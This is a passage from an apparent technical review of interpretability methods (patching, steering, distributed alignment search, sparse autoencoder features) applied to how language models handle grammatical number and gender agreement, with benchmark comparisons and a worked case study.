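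If clamping the plural feature makes the model continue "The author" with "are", this shows that forcing the feature is sufficient to produce the plural verb. It doesn't show that the model depends on the feature when it writes "are" without intervention. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, that steering a few features can change behaviour even when many features represent the concept. Zeroing features removes the concept completely only if the researcher has found every feature that represents it.

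The result also depends on the steering strength. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried 14 strengths in *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering, and found that stronger steering consistently made the answers less relevant to the user's request. Steering that fails at one strength may therefore work at another, and success far outside the feature's normal range is little evidence of how the model normally works.

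Features that respond to a concept are often poor at making the model produce it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features on both in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the logit lens gives for a feature. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among these 20. The output score measures how much more likely the model is to produce one of the 20 after the neutral prompt "In my experience," when the researchers force the feature on.

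A feature in layer 8 that is active on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0, and moderate steering with it produced fluent text about hair. High input scores were typical of the first half of the layers and high output scores of the last third. Few features scored high on both, and many in the layers between scored low on both. A feature for plural subjects could easily be among those low scorers, since it may affect verbs only after later layers have processed it.

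### Following the effect through the model

Suppose that in "The authors near the senators", feature A marks the plural noun at "authors", and feature B, in a later layer at "senators", seems to indicate that a plural verb comes next. Patching A into the singular sentence raises m by 4 and also switches B on. The rise in m may depend on B, or B may switch on without affecting the verb. To find out, the researcher patches A again while holding B at its value from the singular run. If m rises by only 1, three quarters of the effect depended on B. If it still rises by 4, none of the effect did. To test whether A affects a third feature through B, the researcher measures that feature instead of m.

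Path patching does something similar for one connection between two components, say from an early attention head to a later MLP. The researcher first runs the model on both sentences and stores all activations. Because the residual stream is a sum, it is then possible to build the input that the MLP would receive if only the head's contribution had changed:

new input = singular stream + (head's plural output − head's singular output).

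Everything between the two components keeps its value from the singular run. The researcher computes the MLP's output from this input, inserts it into the singular run, and runs the later layers. If m changes, this shows that the MLP uses something from the head that affects the verb. If m does not change, the head may still work through the components in between, which this method holds fixed.

Connections can give a much more compact explanation than whole components. Mueller and colleagues compared both kinds of circuit, a circuit being the part of a model that is supposed to perform a task. They measure how faithful a circuit C is to the full model N by

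f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the full model. On the prompts about Mary and John, the average distance from 1 over circuits of many sizes was 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B when they selected connections and 0.19 when they selected components, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. (They used gradient-based estimates for both selections.) Part of the gap comes from how they count size, because including a component means including all its outgoing connections.

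Patching every connection exactly was not always better than estimating the effects. In the small model Qwen-2.5-0.5B, exact patching had a distance of 0.49 (lower is better), against 0.02 for the best family of estimates. The exact method is slow, so it was run on fewer examples. The paper also notes that the effects of patching connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together.

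Attention knockout stops one position from reading another. Before a head at " senators" converts its query-key products into weights, the researcher sets the product for "authors" to minus infinity, which makes that weight zero. The other weights increase so that the total is still 1. For example, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Researchers usually do this for all heads in a range of layers. If m falls sharply when they block layers 4 to 6 but not when they block other layers, m depends on information that the last position reads from "authors" in layers 4 to 6.

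Blocking attention to the subject noun hides its number, but also which noun it is and that it is the subject, so an effect doesn't show that the model used number. The block also shifts attention weight to other positions, which can have effects too, so it helps to block another position with a similar weight as a control. When knockout has no effect, the information may have passed through " near", which the model can still read because the block doesn't cover it.

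Arora and colleagues found signs of such a detour in Pythia-1B. After "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the model can continue with "any", but if the sentence starts with "The athlete" instead, it needs "some". Swapping a learned direction between the two sentences changed the prediction when the swap was made at "that" in early layers, at "has" in middle layers and at "landed" in later ones. During training, the model first moved the information straight to the end and added the intermediate stops later. The pattern suggests a relay, but each swap shows only that the information at that position is sufficient to change the prediction. Knockout or path patching would be needed to show that "has" gets the information from "that".

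### Learning the direction with distributed alignment search

The interventions so far start from a given direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns one by intervening. It takes a base sentence and a source sentence, "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", with activations b and s at the same layer and position. For a direction a of length one, it replaces the base's component along a with the source's:

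b′ = b + (s·a − b·a) a.

In two dimensions, let a = (0.6, 0.8), the base b = (5, 0) and the source s = (0, 10). The component along a is 3 for b and 8 for s, so the swap adds 5a = (3, 4) to b and gives b′ = (8, 4). The component of b′ along a is now 8, the same as the source's, and its component at right angles to a is unchanged from b.

The search starts with a random direction *a* and keeps the model's weights fixed. For each pair, it performs the swap, computes the probability of the source's answer (here " are"), and adjusts *a* to raise that probability. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, needed only 100 steps with four pairs each. They trained a separate direction for every layer and position, used only pairs the model handles correctly, and tested each direction on 100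 new pairs.

Like a probe, DAS can overfit to the nouns in its training pairs, so the test must use words that are not in those pairs. In MIB, the hidden test set for the prompts about Mary and John uses names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data.

DAS can also learn to produce arbitrary answers, and testing on new words doesn't solve this problem. To measure it, Arora and colleagues repeat the search with arbitrary answers. In their gender task, for instance, "dog" replaces "he" and "give" replaces "she". The sentences remain in the same two groups, so this control tests whether the search can connect the distinction between the groups to unrelated words, not whether the model's activity distinguishes them. Selectivity is the effect with the real answers minus the effect with the arbitrary ones.

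On Pythia-1B, DAS had about three times the effect of probes but was less selective, which suggests that most of its advantage came from its ability to push the output towards whatever words it was trained to produce. DAS was more selective than probes in the smallest Pythia model, equally selective at 70 million parameters, and less selective in all larger models. It even found an effect in Pythia-1B before the model was trained.

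Boguraev and colleagues use random answers differently. They keep the learned direction fixed and check whether it also shifts predictions between "dog" and "run" after "The man" and "The men", which a good direction should not do. They also test it with grammatical answers that were not in its training. A direction for number should still work on a new pair of singular and plural words, but a direction that merely promotes "are" should not. Retraining on arbitrary answers shows what the search can learn, and testing the finished direction shows what it learned in this case, so a study that relies on DAS should report both controls.

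### Specificity

An intervention on gender should turn "he" into "she" without turning "is" into "are" or "lies" into "lied". To check this, the researcher applies the same intervention to prompts for each choice and measures all three logit differences. If the "he"/"she" difference moves by 5 and the other two by 0.2, the intervention is specific. If the "is"/"are" difference moves by 3, the direction may mix gender with number, or the intervention may be disturbing the model generally.

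Choosing comparison prompts takes care, because a language can link two properties. English distinguishes "he" from "she" in the singular but uses "they" for both in the plural. An intervention that makes a pronoun plural will therefore weaken both "he" and "she", which is correct behaviour rather than a side effect on gender.

De Cao and colleagues built specificity into their search by penalising changes to the model's other predictions, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. When they changed the LSTM's neurons at every word, the penalty cut the divergence from 0.208 to 0.075, while the share of verbs they could switch fell only from 99.8% to 99.3%. This took three or four of the 1,300 neurons. When they changed neurons only at the subject, they needed five and could switch 89% of verbs.

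Boguraev and colleagues test whether a direction learned from one construction also affects others. They apply each number direction to sentences about pronoun gender and to embedded questions such as "I know what she saw", and they apply the directions learned from each of these constructions to the others. In four multilingual models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, directions had a significantly larger effect on the same construction in other languages than on different constructions.

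For factual knowledge, researchers often use RAVEL, a test that includes facts about cities. After an intervention that changes the country of "Paris" to that of Tokyo, the model should place Paris in Japan but still answer that people in Paris speak French. Karvonen and colleagues score the intended change and the absence of unintended changes separately, then average the two scores.

### SAE features against supervised directions

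CausalGym compared methods on grammar but did not include SAEs. Mueller and colleagues did include them, using RAVEL and several reasoning tasks. An intervention counts as correct if the model's answer matches the expected one, and half of the RAVEL questions concern a property that should stay the same. An intervention that changes everything about the city, or nothing, would therefore get roughly half of them right. These are the percentages for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers:

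| What the researchers swap | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned with DAS | 75 | 57 | 62 |
| Selected coordinates of the residual stream | 66 | 53 | 54 |
| Selected SAE features | 64 | 49 | 53 |
| The whole residual stream | 48 | 49 | 45 |

The SAE features did no better than plain coordinates, although the same supervised procedure selected both. The methods ranked in the same order on Llama-3.1-8B. DAS's lead is less surprising, because it is the only method here that learns its directions from the task. MIB has no tasks on agreement or negation, so the result may not carry over to grammar. A single straight direction also may not be the best that supervision can do. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on MIB, reports substantial improvements from nonlinear methods. Because these methods are more flexible,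 controls with arbitrary answers are even more important.

The type of SAE and its training data also matter. For GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues computed supervised features for the prompts about Mary and John by averaging. For example, the feature for "Mary" as the correct answer is the average activation on all prompts with that answer minus the average on all prompts. In the first version of the study, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) found that SAE features were worse than these supervised features at editing the names and their order. The 2025 version added newer SAE designs, and some did about as well as the supervised features when trained on the task's own prompts. Such training favours the SAEs, since researchers usually use ones trained on general text.

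Wu and colleagues tested steering with 500 concepts on the two Gemma-2 models. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency, and the score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. They separately measured how well each method detects the concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
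|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both purposes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Detection and steering performance are barely related in AxBench. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples made detection far better but steering slightly worse. Probes detected almost perfectly but steered worst, although in CausalGym they came second only to DAS. CausalGym tests a direction by swapping a value between two matched sentences and measuring the effect on one word, while AxBench pushes the model along the direction for a whole answer.

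Later work has narrowed the gap for SAEs, mainly by choosing features differently. Arad and colleagues dropped features with low output scores and reached 0.546 in layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model and 0.470 in layer 31, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 reported in AxBench. Selection does not account for all of this gain, because their scores without any filter were already 0.293 and 0.387. Filtering also appears to remove the concepts whose features work badly, which would leave an easier set than the one used to test the other methods.

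Jørgensen and Hansen doubted the published labels. They labelled features of the same model by matching their activity to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. On several of the sites, steering then came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. Prompting still worked better. Dropping the output score from their selection made little difference, so features chosen mostly for what activates them could also produce the concept when the labels were good. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is still not best. Features whose directions resemble a probe's tend to steer about equally well, so a ranking can miss useful ones.

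SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with each other, but it also shows that a few SAE features detect concepts better than the same number of residual-stream coordinates. That advantage disappeared in MIB's causal tests. Two of SAEBench's scores involve ablation. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe for professions trained on data in which profession and gender coincide, then zeroes the features most associated with gender and checks whether the probe gets better at recognising professions. Targeted probe perturbation zeroes the features for one class and checks whether only the probe for that class gets worse.

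*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) advises against using either score to evaluate SAEs. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as an SAE's training progressed, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse. With 50 removed, targeted probe perturbation scores for the same SAE varied by 23% of their mean across random seeds, compared with only 0.2% for the combined RAVEL score. Another advantage of RAVEL is that it measures what the language model answers. The two ablation scores measure changes in a probe, so they would be the same even if the model ignored the features.

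## A worked case: choosing singular or plural verbs

Solinsky and Pakhomov combine most of these methods in one study of how Pythia-70M chooses between singular and plural verbs. They check part of the result on two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, but only for features in the table of token vectors.

### Sentences and features

The study uses four sets of sentence pairs. Within a pair, only the number of the noun that controls the verb changes.

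| Set | Example | The next verb agrees with |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The dogs in the park | dogs |
| Relative clause | The dogs that the woman sees | dogs |
| Long relative clause | The birds that he's out in the woods looking for | birds |
| Inside a relative clause | The man that the dogs | dogs |

Three of the sets come from Marks and colleagues. The 200 pairs with long relative clauses are new, written with ChatGPT and edited by hand. In the last set, the noun comes right before the verb, so no attention head has to move the noun's grammatical number to another position.

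Solinsky and Pakhomov trained SAEs on the vectors that each attention layer and each MLP adds to the residual stream, and others on the token vectors at the start of the model and the output vectors at its end. A feature's name gives its location and number. For example, 0:mlp:134 is feature 134 in the output of the first MLP (layers count from zero), we:97 is a feature of the token vectors, and wu:3016 is a feature of the output vectors. Nearly all the SAEs explained 80% to 90% of the variance. SAEs for an untrained copy of Pythia-70M explained about as much, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the features relate to grammar.

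### A score built from 367 verb pairs

The 367 verb pairs leave out forms that are often nouns, such as "houses", which is a verb in "the city houses ten thousand people" but a noun in "the city houses are small".

For each pair, the score starts from the logit difference, ln(p_s / p_p), where p_s and p_p are the probabilities of the singular and plural forms. It is positive when the model favours the singular. Rare verbs make this noisy. After "The dogs that the cat sees", Pythia-70M gives the wrong form "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct form "shoot" only 0.00005. The researchers therefore multiply each logit difference by a weight,

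w = −1 / ln(p_s + p_p).

A verb pair with a combined probability of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.43, and a pair with 0.0001 gets 0.11. The first pair is a thousand times as probable but counts only about four times as much. If weights were proportional to probability, almost all the weight would go to "is/are", "has/have" and "does/do".

Two more factors penalise side effects. They equal 1 if an intervention does not change the total probability of each verb pair or of all other words, and are smaller otherwise. An intervention is therefore not penalised for replacing "is" with "are", but its score drops if it makes the model produce a different verb or no verb.

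### From screening to swapping

Testing every feature with this score would take too long, so the researchers screen them first. A feature must pass the Cliff's delta cutoff of 0.7, and a gradient-based estimate of its effect on the score must be among the 100 highest or 100 lowest at its position.

They then test the remaining features with activation patching. For example, they run the model on "The dogs in the park" but give the feature at "dogs" its value from "The dog in the park". The strength of the effect is

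strength = (patched plural − plural) / (singular − plural),

where each term is a score. Suppose the singular sentence scores 2.5, the plural one −2.5 and the patched plural one 0.3. The strength is then (0.3 + 2.5) / (2.5 + 2.5) = 0.56. One feature has moved the score 56% of the way from plural to singular, just far enough for singular verbs to come out ahead.

The reverse swap puts the plural value into the singular sentence, and its strength is (patched singular − singular) / (plural − singular). For a plural feature, the first swap tests necessity and the reverse swap tests sufficiency. Solinsky and Pakhomov average each strength over all pairs in a set and keep a feature if either average exceeds 0.2. Yao and colleagues apply the same formula to neurons and attention heads and call the result sufficiency.

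The penalties for side effects can distort these strengths. Suppose a patch has no effect on number but disturbs the model enough to multiply the score by 0.6. The plural score then rises from −2.5 to −1.5, and the strength is 1/5, which reaches the cutoff of 0.2. Swapping between two nearly identical sentences will rarely disturb the model that much, but it would be safer to report the penalties separately from the logit differences.

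Each cell gives the strength of the dominant feature among a model's token vectors, first for the swap towards the singular and then for the swap towards the plural.

| Model and feature | Prepositional phrase | Relative clause | Inside a relative clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, we:97 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, we:533 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
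| Llama-3.1-8B, we:440 | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

A strength of 1.10 means that the patched plural sentences favoured singular verbs more than the real singular sentences did. With the scores from the example, Gemma's 0.56 for relative clauses would change the preferred verb form. Its 0.26 in the other direction would only lower the singular score from 2.5 to 1.2.

Pythia-70M has seven other such features for relative clauses. Several are strongest on one kind of noun, such as people and organisations ("soldiers", "companies") for we:108 and objects ("lamps", "trucks") for we:1173. The effects of removing each of the eight features add up to 3.6 towards the singular, but the effects of adding each one add up to only about 0.8 towards the plural. This would make sense if the later layers favour a plural verb only when several plural features are present together. If any one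 feature were enough, removing one would do little and adding one would do a lot.

Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B have fewer relevant features for the same sentences, three in Gemma and two in Llama. The gradient-based screening missed some of the larger models' features, so the researchers patched every feature of the token vectors, 16,384 in Gemma and 32,768 in Llama. The same exhaustive search in Pythia-70M found no additional relevant features.

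### A feature that works only when forced

Solinsky and Pakhomov also found a feature, 4:mlp:961, that looked like an important part of the mechanism. When they forced it on at the last token of sentences such as "The dog that the woman sees", plural verbs consistently became much more likely across the set.

They then recorded the feature's values in the same kinds of sentences without changing anything. The values depended on the noun inside the relative clause ("woman" or "women"), which has no bearing on the main verb, and not on the main subject ("dog" or "dogs"). They concluded that Pythia-70M does not use this feature for agreement across a relative clause.

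For these sentences, the feature is sufficient when forced, but the other three claims from the previous section fail. The feature isn't active when the behaviour occurs. In "The dogs that the woman sees", the next verb should be plural, but the feature has its low, singular value. The plural verb therefore can't depend on a plural signal from the feature, and the feature can't carry the number of "dogs" to the verb if it doesn't respond to "dogs".

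The feature may still have a normal use. After "The man that the dogs", the next verb agrees with "dogs", the noun inside the clause, and the circuit for such sentences includes plural-verb features from the same MLP.

Steering alone would have put 4:mlp:961 into the wrong circuit. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore require a feature's normal values to fall into two separate ranges, one for when the behaviour is appropriate and one for when it isn't. Swapping values between real sentences gives some of the same protection, because if a feature has the same value in both sentences of a pair, the swap changes nothing and the strength is zero.

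### The circuit in Pythia-70M

To connect the features, the researchers apply the strength formula again, with a later feature's value in place of the verb score. If an effect might pass through features in between, they hold those at their normal values and repeat the swap. They drop the direct connection if its strength falls below 0.2.

In "The man that the dogs", the last token is the noun "dogs", and at that position the model turns the noun's number into a preference for a singular or plural verb. For the longer sentences, the model uses two routes.

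The direct route goes from the subject to the last token. Feature 0:mlp:134 is active on plural nouns, and 5:attn:966 at the last token promotes plural verbs. In sentences with a relative clause, setting the noun feature to its singular value moves the verb feature 75% of the way to its own singular value. One attention head in layer 5 carries a little over half of this influence.

The other route passes through one intermediate token, the one right after the subject, such as "that". A plural feature there, 2:attn:4007, raises the plural-verb feature 4:attn:429 at the last token, and a singular feature, 2:attn:1119, lowers it. A plural subject also weakens the singular feature, so it lowers the plural-verb feature less. The researchers found no route with more than one intermediate token, even in the long sentences.

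The strongest influence on the verb in all four sets was the suppression of wu:3016, a feature that promotes singular forms such as "is", "includes" and "involves". It is active by default, and plural nouns suppress it. A feature that promotes plural verbs directly, wu:2871, matters less. The study does not explain what activates wu:3016. Finding out would require comparing prompts that need a verb next with prompts that need something else.

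The two-step route also explains some of the model's mistakes. When the main subject is plural, 4:attn:429 is active on all the tokens of the relative clause, not only where the main verb is due. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister", but the feature still raises the probability of a plural verb. Removing it from the last token made singular verbs more likely and undid much of the error. The researchers predicted a specific mistake from the circuit and reduced it by changing one feature, which is good evidence that the model uses that feature.

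The circuit does not explain why the attention head reads from the subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained an SAE on the head's queries and keys, then removed its 1,024 features from the query one at a time. For 11.0% of the features, removal cut the noun's influence on the verb feature by more than half. Removing random directions did the same in 11.6% of cases, so the researchers abandoned these features.

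### How much of the behaviour a circuit explains

The strengths describe single features and connections, so they don't measure how well the whole circuit accounts for the choice of verb. Marks and colleagues did measure this for their own agreement circuits in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using faithfulness, the share of the full model's logit difference that a circuit preserves.

About 100 nodes explained more than half of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so in Gemma-2-2B. In these circuits, a node is one SAE feature, or one SAE error term, at one token position. Circuits made of single coordinates of the model's activations needed around 1,500 nodes to explain half of the behaviour in Pythia-70M and around 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. The comparison is biased in favour of the SAEs, because an error term counts as one node although it is a whole vector.

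The faithfulness scores also leave out the first third of each circuit, because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences contain different words from the ones used to find the circuit. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that the early noun features would work for new nouns, even though the choice of verb starts with those features.

The circuits that Marks and colleagues inspected by hand are smaller. For agreement across a relative clause, they raised the cutoff until the circuit had 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B. Each has a faithfulness of 0.21, so the diagrams small enough to read account for only about a fifth of the behaviour. Removing only a few of the features from the full model still eliminated its performance on the task, so a small group of features is necessary for agreement, though far from sufficient without the rest of the model.

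Even so, the mechanism looks much like the one Solinsky and Pakhomov describe. In both models, some features detect the subject's number and promote the matching verb form. Others detect the boundaries of a prepositional phrase or relative clause and help move information about the subject's number to its end. The circuits for these two structures share more than 85% of their features. The two studies share some sentences, but they trained different SAEs for Pythia-70M and searched in different ways, so their agreement on two routes is some evidence for them.

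Gemma-2-2B has another kind of feature, which tracks a noun's grammatical number throughout its phrase. One such feature is active across phrases with a plural main noun but switches off on singular distractors inside them. Pythia's 4:attn:429 stays on in similar places, which is how it causes errors.

Agreement can be described compactly without an SAE. Yao and colleagues found that 18 neurons and one attention head capture the main channel for agreement in Pythia-1B. The head passes on grammatical number along a single direction. The circuit also works for other sentence structures and for sentences from Wikipedia.

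### Is singular the default?

Almost all the noun features in these searches mark the plural. In Pythia-70M, singular noun features appeared only with the long relative clauses. The token vectors of the two larger models included only one singular noun feature, in Llama-3.1-8B. Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that the models mark plural nouns and treat the singular as the default. They reason that SAE training discourages negative values, so if singular nouns had their own mark, the SAE should have given it a separate feature.

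But the same property of SAEs could produce this result from a model that marks both singular and plural. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that SAEs restricted to non-negative values either split a two-sided concept into two features or lose one side of it. They propose an SAE whose features can be negative, and show a feature that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

An SAE could lack a singular feature even if the model represents both singular and plural. Suppose the model represents a singular noun as n − a and a plural noun as n + a, where n is what all nouns share and a is the number direction. An SAE could learn separate features for n, −a and a, and would then need two active features for every noun. It could also learn one feature for n − a and another for 2a, and would then need one active feature for a singular noun and two for a plural noun. Training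 favours using fewer active features, so it favours the second solution, especially if singular nouns are more common in the text. A researcher would then find a general noun feature and a plural feature, even though the model represents singular and plural as opposite shifts from n.

The strengths of the swaps are better evidence, because both swaps move the activation by the same distance, so any difference in their effects must come from how the later layers respond (or from the penalties). In Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, removing a plural feature usually had more effect than adding one, as we would expect if the model needs positive evidence for a plural verb. But in Llama-3.1-8B, adding the dominant feature had more effect than removing it.

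*Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) also found a singular default, in an LSTM and without using SAEs. The paper separated the contribution of the input words from that of the network's intercepts, the constants it adds whatever the input. With only the intercepts' contribution, the network chose the correct verb for at least 97% of singular subjects but no more than a third of plural ones. Without the intercepts, it was correct for nearly all plural subjects but only 60% to 76% of singular ones. The plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as frequent as the singular forms in the training text, so the default did not simply reflect the more common form.

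Transformers show a similar preference early in training. Yao and colleagues examined Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M with different random starting points. After 512 training steps, all favoured singular verbs whatever the subject. By step 2,000 of 143,000, they had largely learned agreement. A trained model may not keep the default it had before it learned the task.

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) finds that a single direction at the last token controls the choice between singular and plural verbs in six models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The model's preference changes almost linearly along this direction, and reversing it makes the model use the wrong number throughout a generated text. Although this looks like a two-sided code, a plural-only code would look the same, because Schiffman subtracts the average activation before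 looking for the direction. If singular sentences had the value 0 and plural ones the value 2, this step would change the values to −1 and 1.

The direction also concerns the last token, where the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb, even though it could mark nouns only when they are plural. Pythia-70M has output features for both singular and plural verbs.

There is fairly good evidence that some models favour a singular verb unless something indicates a plural. The evidence that singular nouns have no mark of their own is much weaker, because it rests mainly on which features the SAEs happened to learn. One way to test this would be to measure where words that have no number, such as prepositions, fall along the number direction. If the model marks only plurals, singular nouns should have about the same value as these words. If it marks both, singular and plural nouns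 should lie on opposite sides of them.

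## Gender agreement

Nouns often don't show their gender the way a plural such as "dogs" shows its number. Nothing in the German word "Mond" (moon) marks it as masculine, so a model has to learn this from the articles, adjectives and pronouns that occur with the word in its training text. Researchers have found gender features that work across many languages, and have used them to change which pronouns a model writes. It is harder to establish what these features represent. The French word "actrice" (actress), for example, takes feminine articles, refers to a woman and is associated with stereotypes about women, so a feature that is active on it could represent any of the three.

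### Features shared across languages

Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether language models keep separate gender features for each language. For each language, they listed the 32 SAE features that most influenced its probe, then compared the lists. They did this in Llama-3-8B, trained on text that was over 90% English, and in Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages.

The lists for different languages overlapped by up to half, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For two lists of 32, an overlap of half means about 21 shared features. The dictionary has about 33,000 features, so two random lists would rarely share any. Feature 22860 was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it. The overlap was about as large in Llama-3-8B as in Aya-23-8B, so shared features don't seem to require training on a balanced mix of languages.

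A feature on the masculine list need not be specific to gender. Masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6% of their multilingual features, compared with an average of 13.9% for pairs of properties. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that many words mark both, such as French "il" (he). A feature active on such words helps both probes, whichever of the two properties it tracks.

When the researchers then removed the features that were on the lists of at least two languages and ran the probes again, average probe accuracy in Llama-3-8B fell to 61%. When they removed only the quarter of these features that mattered in the most languages, accuracy fell almost as far, to 64%. These averages cover all the grammatical properties in the study, so the figures for gender alone may differ.

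Some drop was almost inevitable, because the researchers had selected the features for their influence on the same probes. The more informative result is that a small set of shared features accounted for most of the drop, even though each language had its own probe. The model did not generate text in this test, so the result does not show whether these features affect what it writes.

A second test, on translation between English, French and German, comes closer to the model's own behaviour. The gender sentences contained names, such as "When Sam was at the park", which continues with "he", and "When Sarah was at the park", which continues with "she". The researchers chose one gender feature by inspecting the texts that activate it. While the model translated, they set this feature to a multiple of its highest recorded value, which can itself make results misleading. They then gave the translation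 to the unmodified model and checked whether the gender probe's output had changed.

In tests on 64 sentences per setting, intervening on a single feature was often enough to change the translation, for example from a feminine to a masculine pronoun, but for some properties it often failed. The outputs of probes for properties other than the targeted one rarely changed, which suggests that the features are specific. However, an intervention with no effect would also leave those outputs unchanged, so this is weak evidence of specificity where the success rate is low.

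Brinkmann and colleagues also noticed that some features with a strong effect on a probe had no similar effect on the text the model wrote. They report this informally and give no count, but it is a good reason not to treat the 61% and 64% as measurements of how much the model's own writing depends on the shared features.

### Swapping the gender of a name

Boguraev and colleagues measured the model's next word directly. In their gender task, "Mary lied because" should continue with "she" and "James lied because" with "he". They used DAS to learn a direction for this choice in one language and applied it to the same task in 12 others. They tested mGPT, tiny-aya-base and the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2.

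In all four models, the directions transferred to pronouns in other languages, where they had a significantly larger effect than in the controls with arbitrary answers or other constructions.

Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax. In a regression over all four models, each additional standard deviation of distance between two languages lowered the transfer score by 0.46 for swaps at the name, 0.32 for swaps at the verb and 0.50 for swaps at "because". The score is a log odds-ratio, the logarithm of the factor by which a swap shifts the odds between the two pronouns, so a drop of 0.46 reduces that factor by a little over a third.

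A third control tested directions on new grammatical answers. Number directions learned with "is" and "are" also worked on "has" and "have". This control was impossible for gender because no second pair of pronouns would work in all 13 languages, so a gender direction might only raise the score of "she" and its translations.

The researchers argue that a direction based on translation would not work better between similar languages, but similar languages also have similar words. For example, the pronouns for "he" and "she" are "él" and "ella" in Spanish, "ele" and "ela" in Portuguese, and "el" and "ea" in Romanian. The study found that syntactic similarity, shared tokens and shared word origins tend to occur together, so their effects can't be separated using the gradient. Directions also transferred between languages with different scripts, which suggests that shared tokens don't fully explain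 the transfer.

The amount of training text may matter too. In mGPT, the languages that gave and received the most gender transfer tended to be those most similar to the rest (a correlation of 0.85) and those with the most training text (0.72). With at most 13 languages, these correlations are too uncertain to choose between the two explanations.

The task concerns the gender of people, not the grammatical gender of nouns. Chinese, Japanese and Korean have no grammatical gender, and the prompts in these languages add titles to the names, such as the Chinese words for "Mr" and "Mrs". A direction that also works in these languages can't represent the grammatical gender of a noun like the German "Mond". The translation test has the same limit, because its gender sentences also use names and pronouns.

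### German articles

The strongest opposing evidence concerns the German words for "the", which vary with the noun's gender and case. Case marks the noun's role in the sentence. For example, the nominative is used for the subject, and the dative is used for the recipient and after certain prepositions.

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
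| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

The twelve combinations of gender and case share six articles. For example, "der" is masculine in "der Mond scheint" (the moon shines) and feminine in "mit der Lampe" (with the lamp). In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) used this overlap to test whether six models, with 109 million to 3.2 billion parameters, work with gender and case or only with particular words.

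Their method changes the model's weights instead of its activations. They took sentences from German Wikipedia, hid the article and computed two gradients. One shows how the weights would have to change to make the correct article more probable, and the other does the same for a chosen alternative. For masculine and feminine nouns in the nominative, the two articles are "der" and "die".

A small network then learns to reproduce the difference between the two gradients, with only a single number h to pass the information through:

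h = tanh(w · g + b), update = h d + c.

Here g is the gradient for the alternative article, and w, d and c are learned lists with one entry per model weight. After training, h is near 1 for a change in one direction, such as "der" to "die", and near −1 for the reverse. For the other ten combinations of gender and case, the researchers use the correct article as its own alternative. The difference is then zero, so the network learns to output an h near zero.

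To test the result, they set h to 1 or −1 and add a multiple of the update to the model's weights. They choose the multiple that raises the target article's probability most while the model keeps at least 99% of its performance on sentences without articles. Then they measure the probability of each article in all twelve combinations.

The clearest result comes from an update trained to turn the feminine "die" into the masculine "der" in the nominative. In every model except Llama-3.2-3B, this update also made "der" more probable in the dative. If the model had a general gender variable and the update changed it from feminine to masculine, "der" should have become less probable there, because the masculine dative is "dem". The genitive showed the same pattern. Drechsel and colleagues call this spillover, because the increase for "der" extends to combinations of gender and case where the grammatical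 rule would require a decrease.

The table gives further examples, showing by how many percentage points each update from "der" to "die" raised the probability of "die" in GermanBERT. Update strength differs between rows, so only values within a row are comparable.

| Combination in which the update was to replace "der" | Masculine nominative | Feminine dative | Feminine genitive |
|---|---|---|---|
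| Masculine nominative | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Feminine dative | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Feminine genitive | 0.66 | 1.40 | 1.85 |

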